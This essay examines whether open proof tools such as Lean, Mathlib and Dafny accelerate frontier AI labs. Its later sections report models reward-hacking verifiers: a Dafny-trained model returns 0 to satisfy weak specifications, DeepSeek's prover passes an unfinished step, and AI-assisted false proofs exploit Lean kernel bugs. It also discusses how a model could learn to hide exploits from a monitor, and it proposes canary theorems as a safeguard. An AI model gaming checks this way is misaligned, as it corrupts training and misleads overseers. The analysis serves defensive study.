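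These two cases show that companies training general models consider formal proof worth including, but they are weaker evidence about the leading labs. The LongCat team claims to lead only among openly available models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish much less about how they train their best general models. AlphaProof comes from a frontier lab, but it is a network separate from Gemini, the lab's general model. Hubert and colleagues mostly describe Gemini helping AlphaProof, by translating the problems, guessing answers and writing the variations on which AlphaProof trained. A lab could use AlphaProof's proofs to train its next general model, but the published account does not describe that.

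### The shortage of verified software

Verified software has no equivalent of Mathlib. Tan estimates that the amount of verified code is orders of magnitude smaller than the contents of mathematical proof libraries. Tan also points out that a mathematical theorem is fixed before anyone tries to prove it, whereas developers of verified software have to work out the specification alongside the program.

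Tan first trained a model on programming exercises adapted to Dafny, in which it had to write code that the verifier would accept. The verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the model had partly learned to exploit weak specifications. Tan then removed the tasks that were easy to exploit and let the model read the verifier's errors and try again. With these changes, training raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. This second result is more informative, and it shows that reinforcement learning with an open verifier can work for software even with little material.

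Bad translations do more damage in training Tan's model than they did in training AlphaProof. AlphaProof only had to settle whether a given statement was true, so even a mistranslated statement gave it useful practice. Tan's model also wrote the program, so a wrong specification could reward a wrong program. A trainer could avoid this by supplying the program and asking only for the proof, but the model would then get no practice at writing code that is easy to verify. Developers of software provers therefore have to spend more effort on each specification than developers of mathematical provers, who can generate tasks easily and tolerate many errors.

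Scores are also lower, although the benchmarks and models differ too much for an exact comparison. In May 2026, Tan reported that a system had solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved tasks from VERINA, a set of programming tasks with Lean specifications. The system split each task into parts and revised its proofs, without any extra training of the model. Tan also built a benchmark from the verification of curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library used in products such as the messaging app Signal. The proofs in that project depend on one another, and Tan describes the early results as weak.

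Skill in mathematics carries over to software to some extent. Leanstral 1.5 was trained mainly on mathematics, yet it proved that the insertion and deletion routines of a real data structure finish within the expected time. The proof took more than 2.7 million tokens. Mistral AI also tried the model on 57 code repositories. After a program translated the code from Rust into Lean, Leanstral guessed what the code was meant to do, wrote properties the code should satisfy, and tried to prove them. If four attempts to prove a property failed, it tried to disprove it. It flagged 47 violated properties, 11 of which pointed to genuine bugs, including five that nobody had reported on GitHub.

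The other 36 flags did not lead to a genuine bug. In each case Leanstral had proved that the translated code broke the stated property, so it had most likely guessed the wrong property. That suggests the problem was a lack of good specifications more than a lack of skill at proof. Mistral did not publish results from before training for the same exercise, so it is unclear how much of the model's ability with software came from its training in mathematics.

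### What a new toolkit could add

The table sets out the before-and-after comparisons for these systems. Most of them compare something other than training with and without an open tool.

| System | Open tools used | Training compute reported | Comparison | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | Lean, Mathlib, public problems | About 80,000 TPU-days for the main stage and 100,000 for translation | 39.4% to 56.1% of held-out Putnam problems | Extra training on variations of each problem, with up to 1,000 times the computing |
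| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Lean, public problem collections | No total | 16 to 49 of 658 Putnam problems | Written reasoning before the proof, and the training that taught it |
| Leanstral 1.5 | Lean, its language server, SafeVerify | No total | 21.9% to 28.9% on tasks from a large Lean project, with one attempt | A new version of the model |
| Dafny model (Tan) | Dafny, adapted programming exercises | – | 9.7% to 31.1% of filtered tasks | Training on the verifier's verdicts, with its errors as feedback |

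The Dafny result comes closest to measuring what a checker contributes to training, but it compares training with the verifier only to no such training. Tan's figures do not show how the model would have done after the same amount of practice on ordinary programming with tests. AlphaProof's main stage has the same limitation. It shows that practice with Lean improved a network that had only imitated human proofs, but not that Lean was better than some other way of using 80,000 TPU-days.

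Without a checker there would be no formal proofs to score, so it makes little sense to ask how much of these gains came from the kernel. A developer could measure the contribution of the other parts by training one copy of a prover on all of Mathlib's proofs and another on half of them, or by giving two copies the same computing time but different numbers of translated problems. Such a comparison would be more useful than another PutnamBench record to a publisher deciding which parts to release.

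A second toolkit may not help as much as Lean did, because labs already have Lean and a new checker adds only what Lean cannot conveniently express. The best reason to think this could still be a lot is AlphaProof's trouble with geometry, where missing definitions shut the system out of an entire subject. ARIA wants its languages to cover power grids, physical machinery and uncertainty, which today's libraries cover much less fully than algebra. If ARIA succeeds, labs could score proofs automatically in subjects where they currently cannot.

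The labs would need some text in the new languages to start, though perhaps not much. AlphaProof started from about 5 million tokens of human-written commands. At roughly ten tokens a line, seL4's 200,000 lines of proof would come to about 2 million tokens, so a few verified projects of that size would match Mathlib's contribution in quantity, if not in variety. If this estimate is right, the worked examples that ARIA releases could matter to a lab even if there are few of them.

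A larger obstacle is the shortage of problems to train on. Google DeepMind had a million mathematics problems to translate into Lean, many with known answers, but nobody has a million clearly stated problems about grid controllers. A model that invents them could easily produce specifications that a useless controller would satisfy. To train on ARIA's languages as intensively as AlphaProof trained on Lean, a lab would need either a generator that produces many sound specifications or enough engineers to write them.

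## Whether frontier labs would have made the same progress without them

If a frontier lab wanted practice problems in ARIA's languages and could not download a generator, it would probably write its own. It has engineers, money and models that can do much of the programming. It could also keep training with Lean and Mathlib, which are already public and which ARIA cannot withdraw. On this view, one more release changes little, because without it the lab would do some extra work and make nearly the same progress.

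A lab with a budget close to the $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on training environments can also pay specialists to write tasks about verified software. But spending on that scale is a reason to doubt that labs would have made the same progress without open tools. They would be unlikely to consider paying outsiders so much if their own staff could quickly produce every task they need.

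### The most time a release can save

Counterfactual acceleration is how much sooner a capability arrives because of a release. Nobody can observe the arrival date both with and without the release, but the release saves a lab at most the time it would need to build an equivalent, buy one or wait for someone else to publish one. It saves that time only if the missing component is limiting the lab's progress. If the lab is waiting for more computing power, a free task generator saves it money but no time.

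Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab would need 12 weeks to rebuild a task generator, and there is a 30% chance that the generator is what limits its progress. The release then saves the lab at most 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 weeks in expectation. The actual saving would be smaller because the lab also has to learn the released software and connect it to its own systems. If that takes four weeks, the maximum falls to 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 weeks.

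The 12-week estimate holds only if the lab starts at once. A lab that had not thought of the generator, or did not think it worth the staff, might start much later, and a release would then save that time too. Withholding ARIA's code would do little to preserve this delay, because ARIA has already published a thesis describing what it wants to build and why.

The answer is different for a smaller developer. A company with a few engineers might need a year to build the same generator, and it has fewer ways to manage without it in the meantime.

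| Invented case | Time to get an equivalent | Chance that it is the limit | Most the release saves, in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab that starts at once | 12 weeks | 30% | 3.6 weeks |
| Frontier lab that would have started 26 weeks later | 38 weeks | 30% | 11.4 weeks |
| Small company | 52 weeks | 60% | 31.2 weeks |

The difference grows when several components are missing. If three components each take 12 weeks, a lab can put three teams on them and finish in 12 weeks, while a company with one team needs 36. A developer that could never afford to build the components might never have them without the release.

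But if a frontier lab already has a capability, the time a small company saves only means that more developers have it, not that it arrives any earlier.

### What general-purpose models could do in 2025

If labs' ordinary training already makes models good at verification, the lack of a toolkit is less likely to be holding them back. In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues tested nine models from several companies on verification, with no extra training. Each model received a specification and usually had five attempts to write both the program and the proof, seeing the checker's errors after a failed attempt.

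The best single model solved 67.5% of the tasks in Dafny, 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean. The better-known figures from this work, 82%, 44% and 27%, count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it.

To measure change over time, the team returned to DafnyBench, an older set of 782 programs in which the model only has to add the annotations that Dafny needs to complete a proof. The best score in June 2024 was 68%, by Claude 3 Opus. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 89% in the new tests, cutting failures by about two-thirds in little more than a year. The 96% in the paper's abstract again combines several models, so it is not comparable with the 68%. This improvement happened without ARIA's toolkit, though other open tools were involved. Dafny is free, and DafnyBench draws partly on public code from GitHub, so the newer model may have seen some of the answers. The scores also don't show whether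 Anthropic used Dafny in training.

Bursuc and colleagues, however, wrote 603 Lean tasks around a new feature for reasoning about what is true before and after a program runs. All nine models together solved only 7.6% of them, compared with about a third of the other Lean tasks. The problems do not seem to have been unusually hard, because the same models solved 78% of them when translated into Dafny and 56% in Verus. Some translations may have made the problems easier, but a gap this wide suggests that the models were unfamiliar with the feature. The team attributes the low score to the feature's newness and expects scores to rise once developers train models on code that uses it. Models would initially have the same problem with a toolkit that used entirely new languages.

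*VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) uses harder tasks. It has 849, made by deleting proofs from eight open-source Rust systems verified with Verus, including an operating system and a memory allocator. The average task has 947 lines, about 50 of them proof. The model received working code and a correct specification, so it had to supply only the proof.

The researchers ran each model in two ways. The first used an ordinary coding agent with Verus, its standard library, a program that detects cheating and a short prompt. The second used a purpose-built system with many specialised agents for different kinds of proof step. Building that system took about 15,600 lines of new Python on top of an earlier one.

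| Model | Ordinary coding agent | Purpose-built system |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 17% | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 67% |

The elaborate system more than doubled the weakest model's score but lowered the strongest model's. It made the model fix one error at a time and stopped after 20 minutes, while Sonnet 4.5 often did better by rewriting large parts of a proof at once. Openly released proving software could therefore help a developer with a weak model a lot, but a frontier lab might do better without it. Sonnet 4.5 probably wasn't relying on memory, since it solved 83% of the tasks from the operating system, whose code was not public when Anthropic released the model.

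Simpler tools remained more useful. Access to the standard library and the cheat detector let GPT-5 solve 26% more tasks and Sonnet 4 24% more, but Sonnet 4.5 only 9% more. Feedback from Verus itself remained important to all of these models, and Sonnet 4.5 ran the verifier about ten times per task.

Expert material could matter more than either. The operating system had 17 functions with unfinished human proofs. Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of the proofs when it could read the partial versions, but only six when it started from scratch. Someone who knew the system had already found much of the argument for each function, so this doesn't show that worked examples from a different project would help as much. But it suggests that a strong model can still benefit from the kind of work that takes an expert months.

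Yang and colleagues also caution that they gave the models well-structured code and finished specifications. They have no evidence that models can divide a whole system into parts and write the right specification for each. If labs lack this skill, a release that teaches it might save them more time than another set of proofs for specifications that are already written.

In the same year, a researcher at Galois used Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, to formalise an old research paper about concurrent programs. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes how the agent wrote 2,535 lines of Lean and got about halfway through the plan, with the researcher acting as project manager. He had first tried specialised proving models from recent papers, but they didn't help much because they could only prove single theorems, and most of his work was choosing definitions, breaking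 up problems and repairing earlier mistakes. He thinks Claude Code could do this work because of its general abilities in planning, software engineering and mathematics.

He also thinks the project probably took longer than it would have by hand. The agent sometimes got a concept wrong, built on the error and had to undo a lot of work. It became noticeably better at proofs when he installed a small add-on that let it inspect the state of a proof and search the code. So a modest tool helped a strong general model, but a lab's engineers could also write a tool like it.

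All these results come from models that the labs have since replaced. They show that by late 2025 general-purpose models could do a good deal of formal verification without ARIA's toolkit or elaborate proving software, although they did much worse when the notation was new.

### What the labs built in 2026

In August 2026, Anthropic had dozens of Claude agents write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had led a community effort to formalise a proof since 2024, and mathematicians expected the work to take years. The agents finished in 11 days, using a general-purpose research model rather than a specialised prover, and produced about six billion output tokens.

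The result has 13 million lines, or about 10.5 million without automatically generated boilerplate, and uses some 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people commented on priorities and offered encouragement but wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. The agents followed an account of Wiles's argument from 1995 rather than simply finishing Buzzard's project, which formalises a more modern proof, as Buzzard explains in *FLT* (2026), a post on his Xena blog.

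OpenAI's recent work is broader. On 6 October it released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the release includes Lean versions of many of the proofs. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal version. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

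More than half of the main results have no formal version yet, so the model evidently did not need a finished Lean proof to produce them. This somewhat supports the view that labs can make rapid progress in mathematical reasoning by other means and translate the results into Lean afterwards. But it reveals little about training, where Lean may have played a larger part. Anthropic also finds that writing Lean seems to help Claude prove new results, because Claude uses partial proofs to check whether an idea works.

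Outsiders can check the published Lean proofs, but not yet how easily the model found them. OpenAI says that a single agent produced nearly every paper in response to a single prompt. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work.

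The labs can also spend heavily on a single problem. In September, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The effort used a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars in computing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. OpenAI published a Lean proof alongside the 166-page paper. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook reports that verifying it in Lean took 17 hours and estimates that people would have needed about 132,800 hours to formalise it. His estimate is rough, because it relies on an old rule of thumb for textbooks and a guess that a research article takes 20 times as much work per page. Even if he is wrong by a factor of ten, labs no longer need to wait for people to write formal proofs.

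Anyone who publishes new Lean material is now adding to a supply that the labs themselves are rapidly enlarging. The Fermat proof is public, so any lab can train on it. A verified system with 200,000 lines of proof, as many as seL4 has, would be about 1.5% as long. Line counts are a poor measure of training value, though, and a model could learn things from a proof about a firewall that it couldn't learn from number theory.

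### The open tools underneath

Anthropic's agents wrote in a language that no frontier lab created. They built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and from an earlier formalisation of a special case of the theorem. Anthropic confirmed that the agents had proved the right statement by comparing it with the version in Mathlib. Without this earlier work, the agents would have had to start from much more elementary mathematics.

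Their first attempts failed even with these foundations. The agents made some early progress but lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic reports that the effort succeeded after the project moved to Prove2Me, an open platform for formal mathematics. Prove2Me keeps a graph of which theorems depend on which, so each agent can see what to attempt next. It stores statements and proofs in separate files, which speeds up Lean, and gives every theorem a plain-language description so that agents can find and reuse it.

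This is the best evidence in the Fermat project against the view that another open tool makes little difference. The agents needed better coordination. In terms of the earlier calculation, the chance that the missing component was limiting progress was close to 100%, at least for this project.

Prove2Me saved Anthropic at most the time it would have needed to build a substitute. The platform's main features look like a few weeks' or months' work for a lab's engineers, though Anthropic gives no estimate. Prove2Me is also not a clear example of an outside release, because Tianyi Peng, who designed it with colleagues at Columbia University, is also an Anthropic researcher. The company might therefore have had something similar even if nobody had published it. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia group behind the platform, says the platform made the proof possible. That may be true of the August proof,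 but a proof without Prove2Me would not necessarily have taken years.

Small users may have gained more from Prove2Me than frontier labs, because people without a lab's budget would find it much harder to write their own coordination system. In a separate experiment that took three days, Anthropic researchers used the platform and three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

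The estimated delay is much longer for Lean and Mathlib. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned from human proofs in Mathlib before it began practising on its own, and a lab writing such a library in 2022 would have needed many specialists and several years. Without Lean alone, the lab could have used Rocq or Isabelle, so Lean contributed less than open proof assistants did as a whole. Without any open proof assistants, AI systems would probably have reached their present level of formal reasoning considerably later.

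The next release may not matter as much, because labs now have the foundation and their models can write much of what they once had to get from others. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) describes a new Lean kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under heavy supervision by one of Lean's developers. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds using eight processor threads. Even with that supervision, the work took far less specialist labour than such a job once required. As models improve, labs can rebuild a missing tool faster, so a release can save them less time. ARIA's own Geolog prototype, most of which Claude wrote, suggests the same.

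Larger projects do create new limits, however. De Moura reports that Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, that another public Lean project has more than 50 million, and that people are proposing libraries of over a billion. The separate kernels that users run to recheck Lean's results cannot yet handle projects of this size. They need more compact files and a way to recheck only what has changed. The fast, parallel checker in ARIA's plans would address a similar problem, and could save labs considerable time if scale becomes their main obstacle. But Lean's developers are already working on the problem and publish their software openly, so ARIA's checker would save labs only the time until Lean's was ready.

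Labs may also start paying for shared open tools. Anthropic offers grants for large scientific projects, and says these projects could include improvements to Lean or Mathlib. If labs fund the open tools they need, new ones would still appear without ARIA's release, though the labs would choose which ones.

### Can the toolkit be both replaceable and invaluable?

In ARIA's published interview about its change of plan, Dalrymple expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive "soon by default", but thought the toolkit could be invaluable to labs.

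The two claims can both hold if training tasks are invaluable to labs but ARIA's tasks in particular are replaceable. Progress "by default" still requires labs to find hard problems for their models, and Dalrymple said they were eager for them. This reading makes his forecast consistent, but it leaves his claim about the toolkit much weaker than it sounds.

The 7.6% score on Lean's new feature supports the earlier suggestion that labs will develop general skill at proof without ARIA, but not fluency in ARIA's languages. However, Yang and colleagues noticed that models searched the Verus library to learn Verus syntax as well as to find theorems, and the strongest model needed the library and cheat detector least. Newer models might learn an unfamiliar language by reading its manual and a few examples while they work. In that case a lab would not have to train on the toolkit, and ARIA's users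 would get much of the benefit as soon as the files were public.

The claims are easiest to reconcile if they concern different subjects. Nearly all the evidence for progress by default comes from mathematics and ordinary software, so it is a weak guide to whether models will learn to specify and verify a power grid, where a proof also depends on a model of the physical equipment. If ARIA produced good tasks of that kind, labs might have no ready substitute, and recreating the tasks could take years of work with engineers who know the grid.

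But Dalrymple's examples were a firewall and a cryptographic protocol, the kinds of software that labs can most easily handle without ARIA. Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, have already proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. For his examples, the default forecast therefore looks well founded and "invaluable" looks too strong. "Invaluable" is more plausible for physical systems, but there ARIA has less reason to assume that the capability will arrive soon on its own.

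ARIA could test this before it publishes the worked examples. It could give several current models the manual for one of its languages and a set of problems, some about ordinary software and some about physical systems, and then repeat the test with a few expert solutions in the prompt. If the models did well from the manual alone, the examples would probably save a lab little time. If they succeeded only with the expert solutions, the examples would be the part of the toolkit most likely to speed up a lab. ARIA could then ask how long it would take a lab to hire the same experts.

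## Whether a proof checker gives a training signal that models cannot cheat

Open tools could change what a frontier lab's models learn, even if they save the lab little time. Dalrymple expected proofs to be much harder than tests to "reward hack", meaning to pass without doing what the trainer wanted. But models have exploited both weak specifications and faults in proof checkers.

### A sorting function that returns nothing

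Suppose a trainer wants a model to write a sorting function, and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. This Lean program meets the specification:

```lean
def emptySort (_ : List Int) : List Int := []

theorem emptySort_sorted (xs : List Int) :
    List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (emptySort xs) := by
  simp [emptySort]
```

The function returns an empty list for every input. An empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order, so Lean correctly accepts the proof, and the training software rewards the model for a function that discards its input.

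The trainer could also require the output to be a permutation of the input, meaning the same numbers the same number of times, in any order. Requiring only that the output be as long as the input would let a list of zeros pass. In Lean, the permutation clause is `List.Perm (emptySort xs) xs`. For the input [3, 1, 2], this would mean that an empty list is a rearrangement of three numbers, which is false, so no proof exists and the cheat fails. If the output must be both sorted and a permutation of the input, every list of integers has exactly one acceptable output. The specification still doesn't require the function to be fast. A program that tries every possible ordering would pass, although 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings.

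A single test would have caught the original cheat, because the program returns [] for [3, 1, 2] instead of [1, 2, 3]. A proof covers every input but only the properties someone wrote down, so a test that compares the whole answer for one input can catch errors the proof misses. Dalrymple's claim is therefore convincing when the specification is complete but can be wrong when it is weak. A trainer who has both a specification and some tests should use both.

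Physical systems have the same problem. If a specification says only that no power line may exceed its rated current, a controller can satisfy it by disconnecting every customer. Requiring that every customer receive power rules this out, but when the grid cannot supply everyone, no controller can meet both requirements. Someone then has to decide who loses power first and add that to the specification.

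### What Tan's model learned to exploit

In Tan's experiments with Dafny, models found gaps in the specifications during training. The training software compared the specification in each attempt with the original and gave no reward if the model had changed it or used one of Dafny's commands for skipping a proof. But the model could often exploit a gap in the original specification.

One task, Cowbell Packing, required only that the answer be at least zero. The model wrote a program that always returned 0, and Dafny verified it. Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm. Its file already contained a helper function that calculated this area, and the specification required the result to equal the helper's output, so the model just called the helper.

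These cheats do different kinds of damage. The Cowbell program is wrong, so rewarding it teaches the model to write useless code. The farm program is correct and would satisfy a user, but the model received the full reward without having to work anything out.

It is unclear how much of the model's rise in score, from 2.2% to 58.1%, came from cheating. Tan examined the answers to five logged problems from a validation set of 265 and found that the verified programs were usually short and became more alike during training. This shows that the model exploited weak specifications, but five problems are too few to show how often. Tan also defines a "hack rate", the share of verified programs that altered the specification or used a forbidden command. The Cowbell program did neither, so it would count as an honest success. A lab could therefore report a low hack rate by this definition and still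 be training its model on worthless tasks.

To repair the data, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate each task from 0 to 3 for difficulty, for how faithfully the specification matched the written description, and for how much of the solution the task gave away. Only 1,149 of the 2,334 Dafny tasks in the vericoding benchmark passed the filter. APPS, the collection of programming exercises used for the first training run, had the lowest pass rate, at 29% (196 of 677 tasks). The rate for DafnyBench was 66%. The filter rejected some tasks only because they were too easy, so the number of rejections overstates the number of bad specifications. The filter also relied on a language model's judgement, and Tan deliberately let through tasks that gave away a little of the answer.

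Training on the filtered tasks was much harder. The average score on unseen problems peaked at 0.247 out of 1 and fell to 0.097 by the end of training. The later system, which improved from 5.4% to 31.1%, used a model with 30 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. It had four attempts at each problem and could read Dafny's errors between them. Its improvement suggests that a model can learn from better specifications, but Tan changed too much at once to show which change helped.

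Tan concludes that filtering made the reward more faithful but sparser. Without easy ways to pass, more groups of attempts fail entirely, and the model learns nothing from them. This gives labs an incentive to keep weak specifications, because scores then climb faster for the same computing time.

A better kernel would not have helped, because Dafny's verdicts were correct. *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, written under the pseudonym Sonny, illustrates the same point with small Lean files. One proves that 2 + 2 = 5 in a number system with only one number, so all numbers are equal. Another changes the meaning of the plus sign. A third defines prime numbers badly and proves that 1 is prime. Lean's official kernel and an independent one accept all three, and only someone who reads the definitions would notice the problem. The files are demonstrations rather than mistakes by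 a model, but a generator that produces thousands of specifications could easily make errors of this kind.

Before training starts, a trainer can automatically catch the crudest faulty specifications by submitting a few useless programs to every task, such as ones that return zero, an empty list or their input unchanged. If Dafny verifies any of them, a person should look at the specification. This check would have flagged both Cowbell Packing and the incomplete sorting task. It would miss a specification that allows only subtler wrong answers, and it would sometimes flag a task for which zero is the right answer.

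### How false proofs got past Lean

A sound specification helps little if the checker accepts a false proof. In practice, the checker includes both the kernel and the software that reads the model's file, passes the proof to the kernel and reports the result.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, the prover that solved 49 Putnam problems, exploited a flaw in this surrounding software. One of its published solutions to the miniF2F benchmark left an important step unfinished and still passed. Lean users discussed the case in May 2025 in a thread titled *A more robust RL pipeline?* (GasStationManager, 2025), which opened with the argument that a model that explores enough will eventually find any flaw. Jason Rute, another participant, thought DeepSeek's researchers had trusted Lean's front end too much, because if the front end drops a theorem, the kernel can report no errors without having checked it. He proposed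 a tool that would also check the axioms and compare the theorem before and after. Comparator and SafeVerify now make this kind of comparison.

Rute expected good standards to rule out all but ingenious exploits, such as a real bug in the kernel. In July 2026, people began to find such bugs with the help of AI.

The best-known case concerns the Collatz conjecture, the claim that you always reach 1 if you repeatedly halve even numbers and replace each odd number n with 3n + 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" in Lean, and the official kernel accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced its acceptance to a soundness bug in the kernel. Once Lean accepts one false statement, a model can use it to prove any other. According to de Moura's account, excerpted in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers had a fix ready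 an hour after the report.

The false proof had also passed a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independent Lean kernel written in Rust. The two kernels had unrelated bugs, and the proof exploited both. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the Lean one. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI had read about the nanoda bug.

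Lean's developers fixed at least five soundness bugs between July and September. The table draws on Lean's release notes of 22 July, 28 July and 14 September 2026.

| Date of fix | Kind of fault | How people found it | Whether other checks helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Missing safeguard against a malicious program in the same process | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator was unaffected |
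| 28 July | Missing check on one class of data types | The Collatz "disproof" | The fault got past Comparator, but current nanoda does not share it |
| 14 September | Answers that depended on the order of earlier questions | OpenAI's internal models | nanoda rejected both known exploits |
| 14 September | A check that the kernel skipped in an unusual case | OpenAI's internal models | nanoda accepted the false proof too |
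| 14 September | Memory error in the software that runs the kernel | OpenAI's internal models | Kernels built on other software were unaffected |

All three September bugs required deliberately constructed input, so a mathematician checking ordinary work was unlikely to encounter them. In a training run, however, the model writes the input and gets a reward whenever it passes. Trainers can reduce the risk of exploits by limiting what the model may submit. Several of these bugs could be triggered only through Lean's features for writing programs that build proofs, and a trainer could forbid most of those features while still accepting ordinary proofs.

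None of this shows that a model found a kernel bug during training. According to the notes, OpenAI's reports came from adversarial testing, in which people asked an AI to break the kernel. But de Moura expects more such cases. After the Collatz episode, he commented, "This is going to keep happening" (quoted in a security notice, Openwall 2026).

Some faults lie outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one in a basic Lean function for handling text, which the security company found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The function's mathematical description did not match what the program did when it ran, so Lean displayed a check mark next to a nonsensical proof. The company stresses that the kernel was not at fault. Some proofs rely on running compiled code, and a trainer who allows them has to trust the compiler as well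 as the kernel. GasStationManager noticed that 11 published solutions by Kimina, another prover, used this method. One that GasStationManager examined seemed harmless because it only counted the members of a small set.

Verified software can also have bugs that its proofs don't cover. Gopinathan's *who watches the watchers* (kirancodes.me) reports tests of lean-zip, a compression library that AI agents wrote and verified. One bug could crash the program and went uncaught because nobody had specified the relevant behaviour. Another was in Lean's runtime, the software that runs Lean programs. Gopinathan found no errors in the code that the proofs covered.

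### Several kernels, including one with a proof

De Moura announced a broader response in October. Lean now has a command that exports a finished project and rechecks it with the official kernel inside a sandbox, which keeps the project from interfering with the computer. A stricter mode also runs four other kernels and a version of the official one that stops when it detects memory corruption rather than risk a wrong answer.

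One of the four is con-leche, the kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent. The proof shows that any set of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. A contradiction has no model, so con-leche's checking algorithm cannot accept a proof of one. The consistency proof would rule out programming mistakes like the missing checks in the table.

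The proof assumes that set theory is consistent, which few mathematicians doubt. It also depends on the official Lean kernel, which checked it. This is somewhat circular, since bugs in that kernel were the reason for the work. A bug could in principle have let through a bad consistency proof, though somebody, or Claude, would have had to hit it by accident or exploit it on purpose. Rechecking the proof with kernels that have different code makes this less likely.

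The proof also doesn't cover the compiler and runtime that turn con-leche into a working program. To reduce the risk from bugs there, Lean's developers used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would have to affect both Lean and Rust to make both kernels accept a false proof, which de Moura considers very unlikely. He also expects the proof for a third kernel, lean4lean, to be finished within months.

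The protection from using several kernels depends on where the false proofs come from. If two kernels each accepted one in a thousand faulty proofs, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only one in a million. This calculation holds for accidental errors but not for proofs that someone has built to exploit faults in both programs, as the Collatz case showed. A model in training falls somewhere between these cases. If it is rewarded only when every kernel accepts a proof, an exploit that works on only one gets no reward, so the model cannot learn the combined exploit one step at a time. But a model that can analyze the source code might construct the whole exploit deliberately.

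The extra checks need not slow training much, because the other kernels only have to check attempts that pass the first kernel. Con-leche also executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel when checking Mathlib. Rute suggested using a quick checker during training and a stricter one for published results, but the lab would then reward the model for any false proof the quick checker accepted, before the stricter one could catch it.

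### Whether a flawed checker could teach deception

GasStationManager's larger worry is that training gives models an incentive to break the checker, and that nobody gets a warning when they succeed. GRPO makes this worse because it assigns a large advantage to a rare success on a hard theorem, whether the model found an honest proof or exploited a bug. Training then makes the exploit more likely, and the model can use it on other theorems it could not prove.

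A model can exploit the checker without intending to deceive. Rute pointed out that DeepSeek's model may have treated its unfinished step as legitimate reasoning. The problem is more serious if the trainer adds a second model to read the proofs and penalise suspicious ones. In an invented example, 40 of 1,000 accepted proofs are cheats, 30 crude and 10 subtle. The second model catches 90% of the crude cheats but only 20% of the subtle ones, leaving 3 crude and 8 subtle. The total falls by almost three-quarters, but the subtle share rises from 25% to 73%. If training continues to reward the remaining cheats, the model learns which ones a careful reader will miss. It might then use the same skill in a research report or a security review, where no kernel checks the work.

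DeepSeek's prover and Tan's model support the first part of this argument, since both learned to earn undeserved rewards. They are much weaker evidence that models learn to hide their exploits or carry the habit into other work. Tan's model could earn its reward without hiding anything, because its answers satisfied the specification as written. It would be a mistake to treat every exploit as practice in lying, or to put off looking for deception until a clear case appears.

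GasStationManager suggests including theorems known to be false among the training tasks, as canaries. If the model "proves" one, the checker must be faulty. A variation includes a theorem and its negation, and signals a fault if the model proves both. This would suit AlphaProof's method, in which the model already chooses at random whether to try to prove or disprove each statement.

Catching a rare exploit takes many canaries. Suppose a trainer includes 100 false theorems as canaries and the model makes eight attempts at each. If the model uses an exploit in 1% of attempts, the trainer is almost certain to see it. If the rate is one in 10,000, the chance is only about 8%. A successful exploit should become more common as training rewards it, so the trainer would probably notice eventually, but perhaps after the model had learned it well. Rute doubted that a language model would try to prove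 something obviously false, so good canaries have to look plausible. GasStationManager fears that if trainers discard the models they catch and keep the rest, they may select models that avoid canaries.

A monitor can also reject good work. GasStationManager asked OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to read DeepSeek's flawed proof without using Lean. Both spotted the unfinished step, but they then rejected another DeepSeek proof that was valid. The models are now old and two proofs are a tiny sample, but the result suggests using a monitor's objections to decide which proofs people should examine instead of feeding them directly into the reward. Training then puts less pressure on the model to fool the monitor. If people find a real exploit, the trainer can repair the checker and restart from a copy of the model saved before the exploit appeared.

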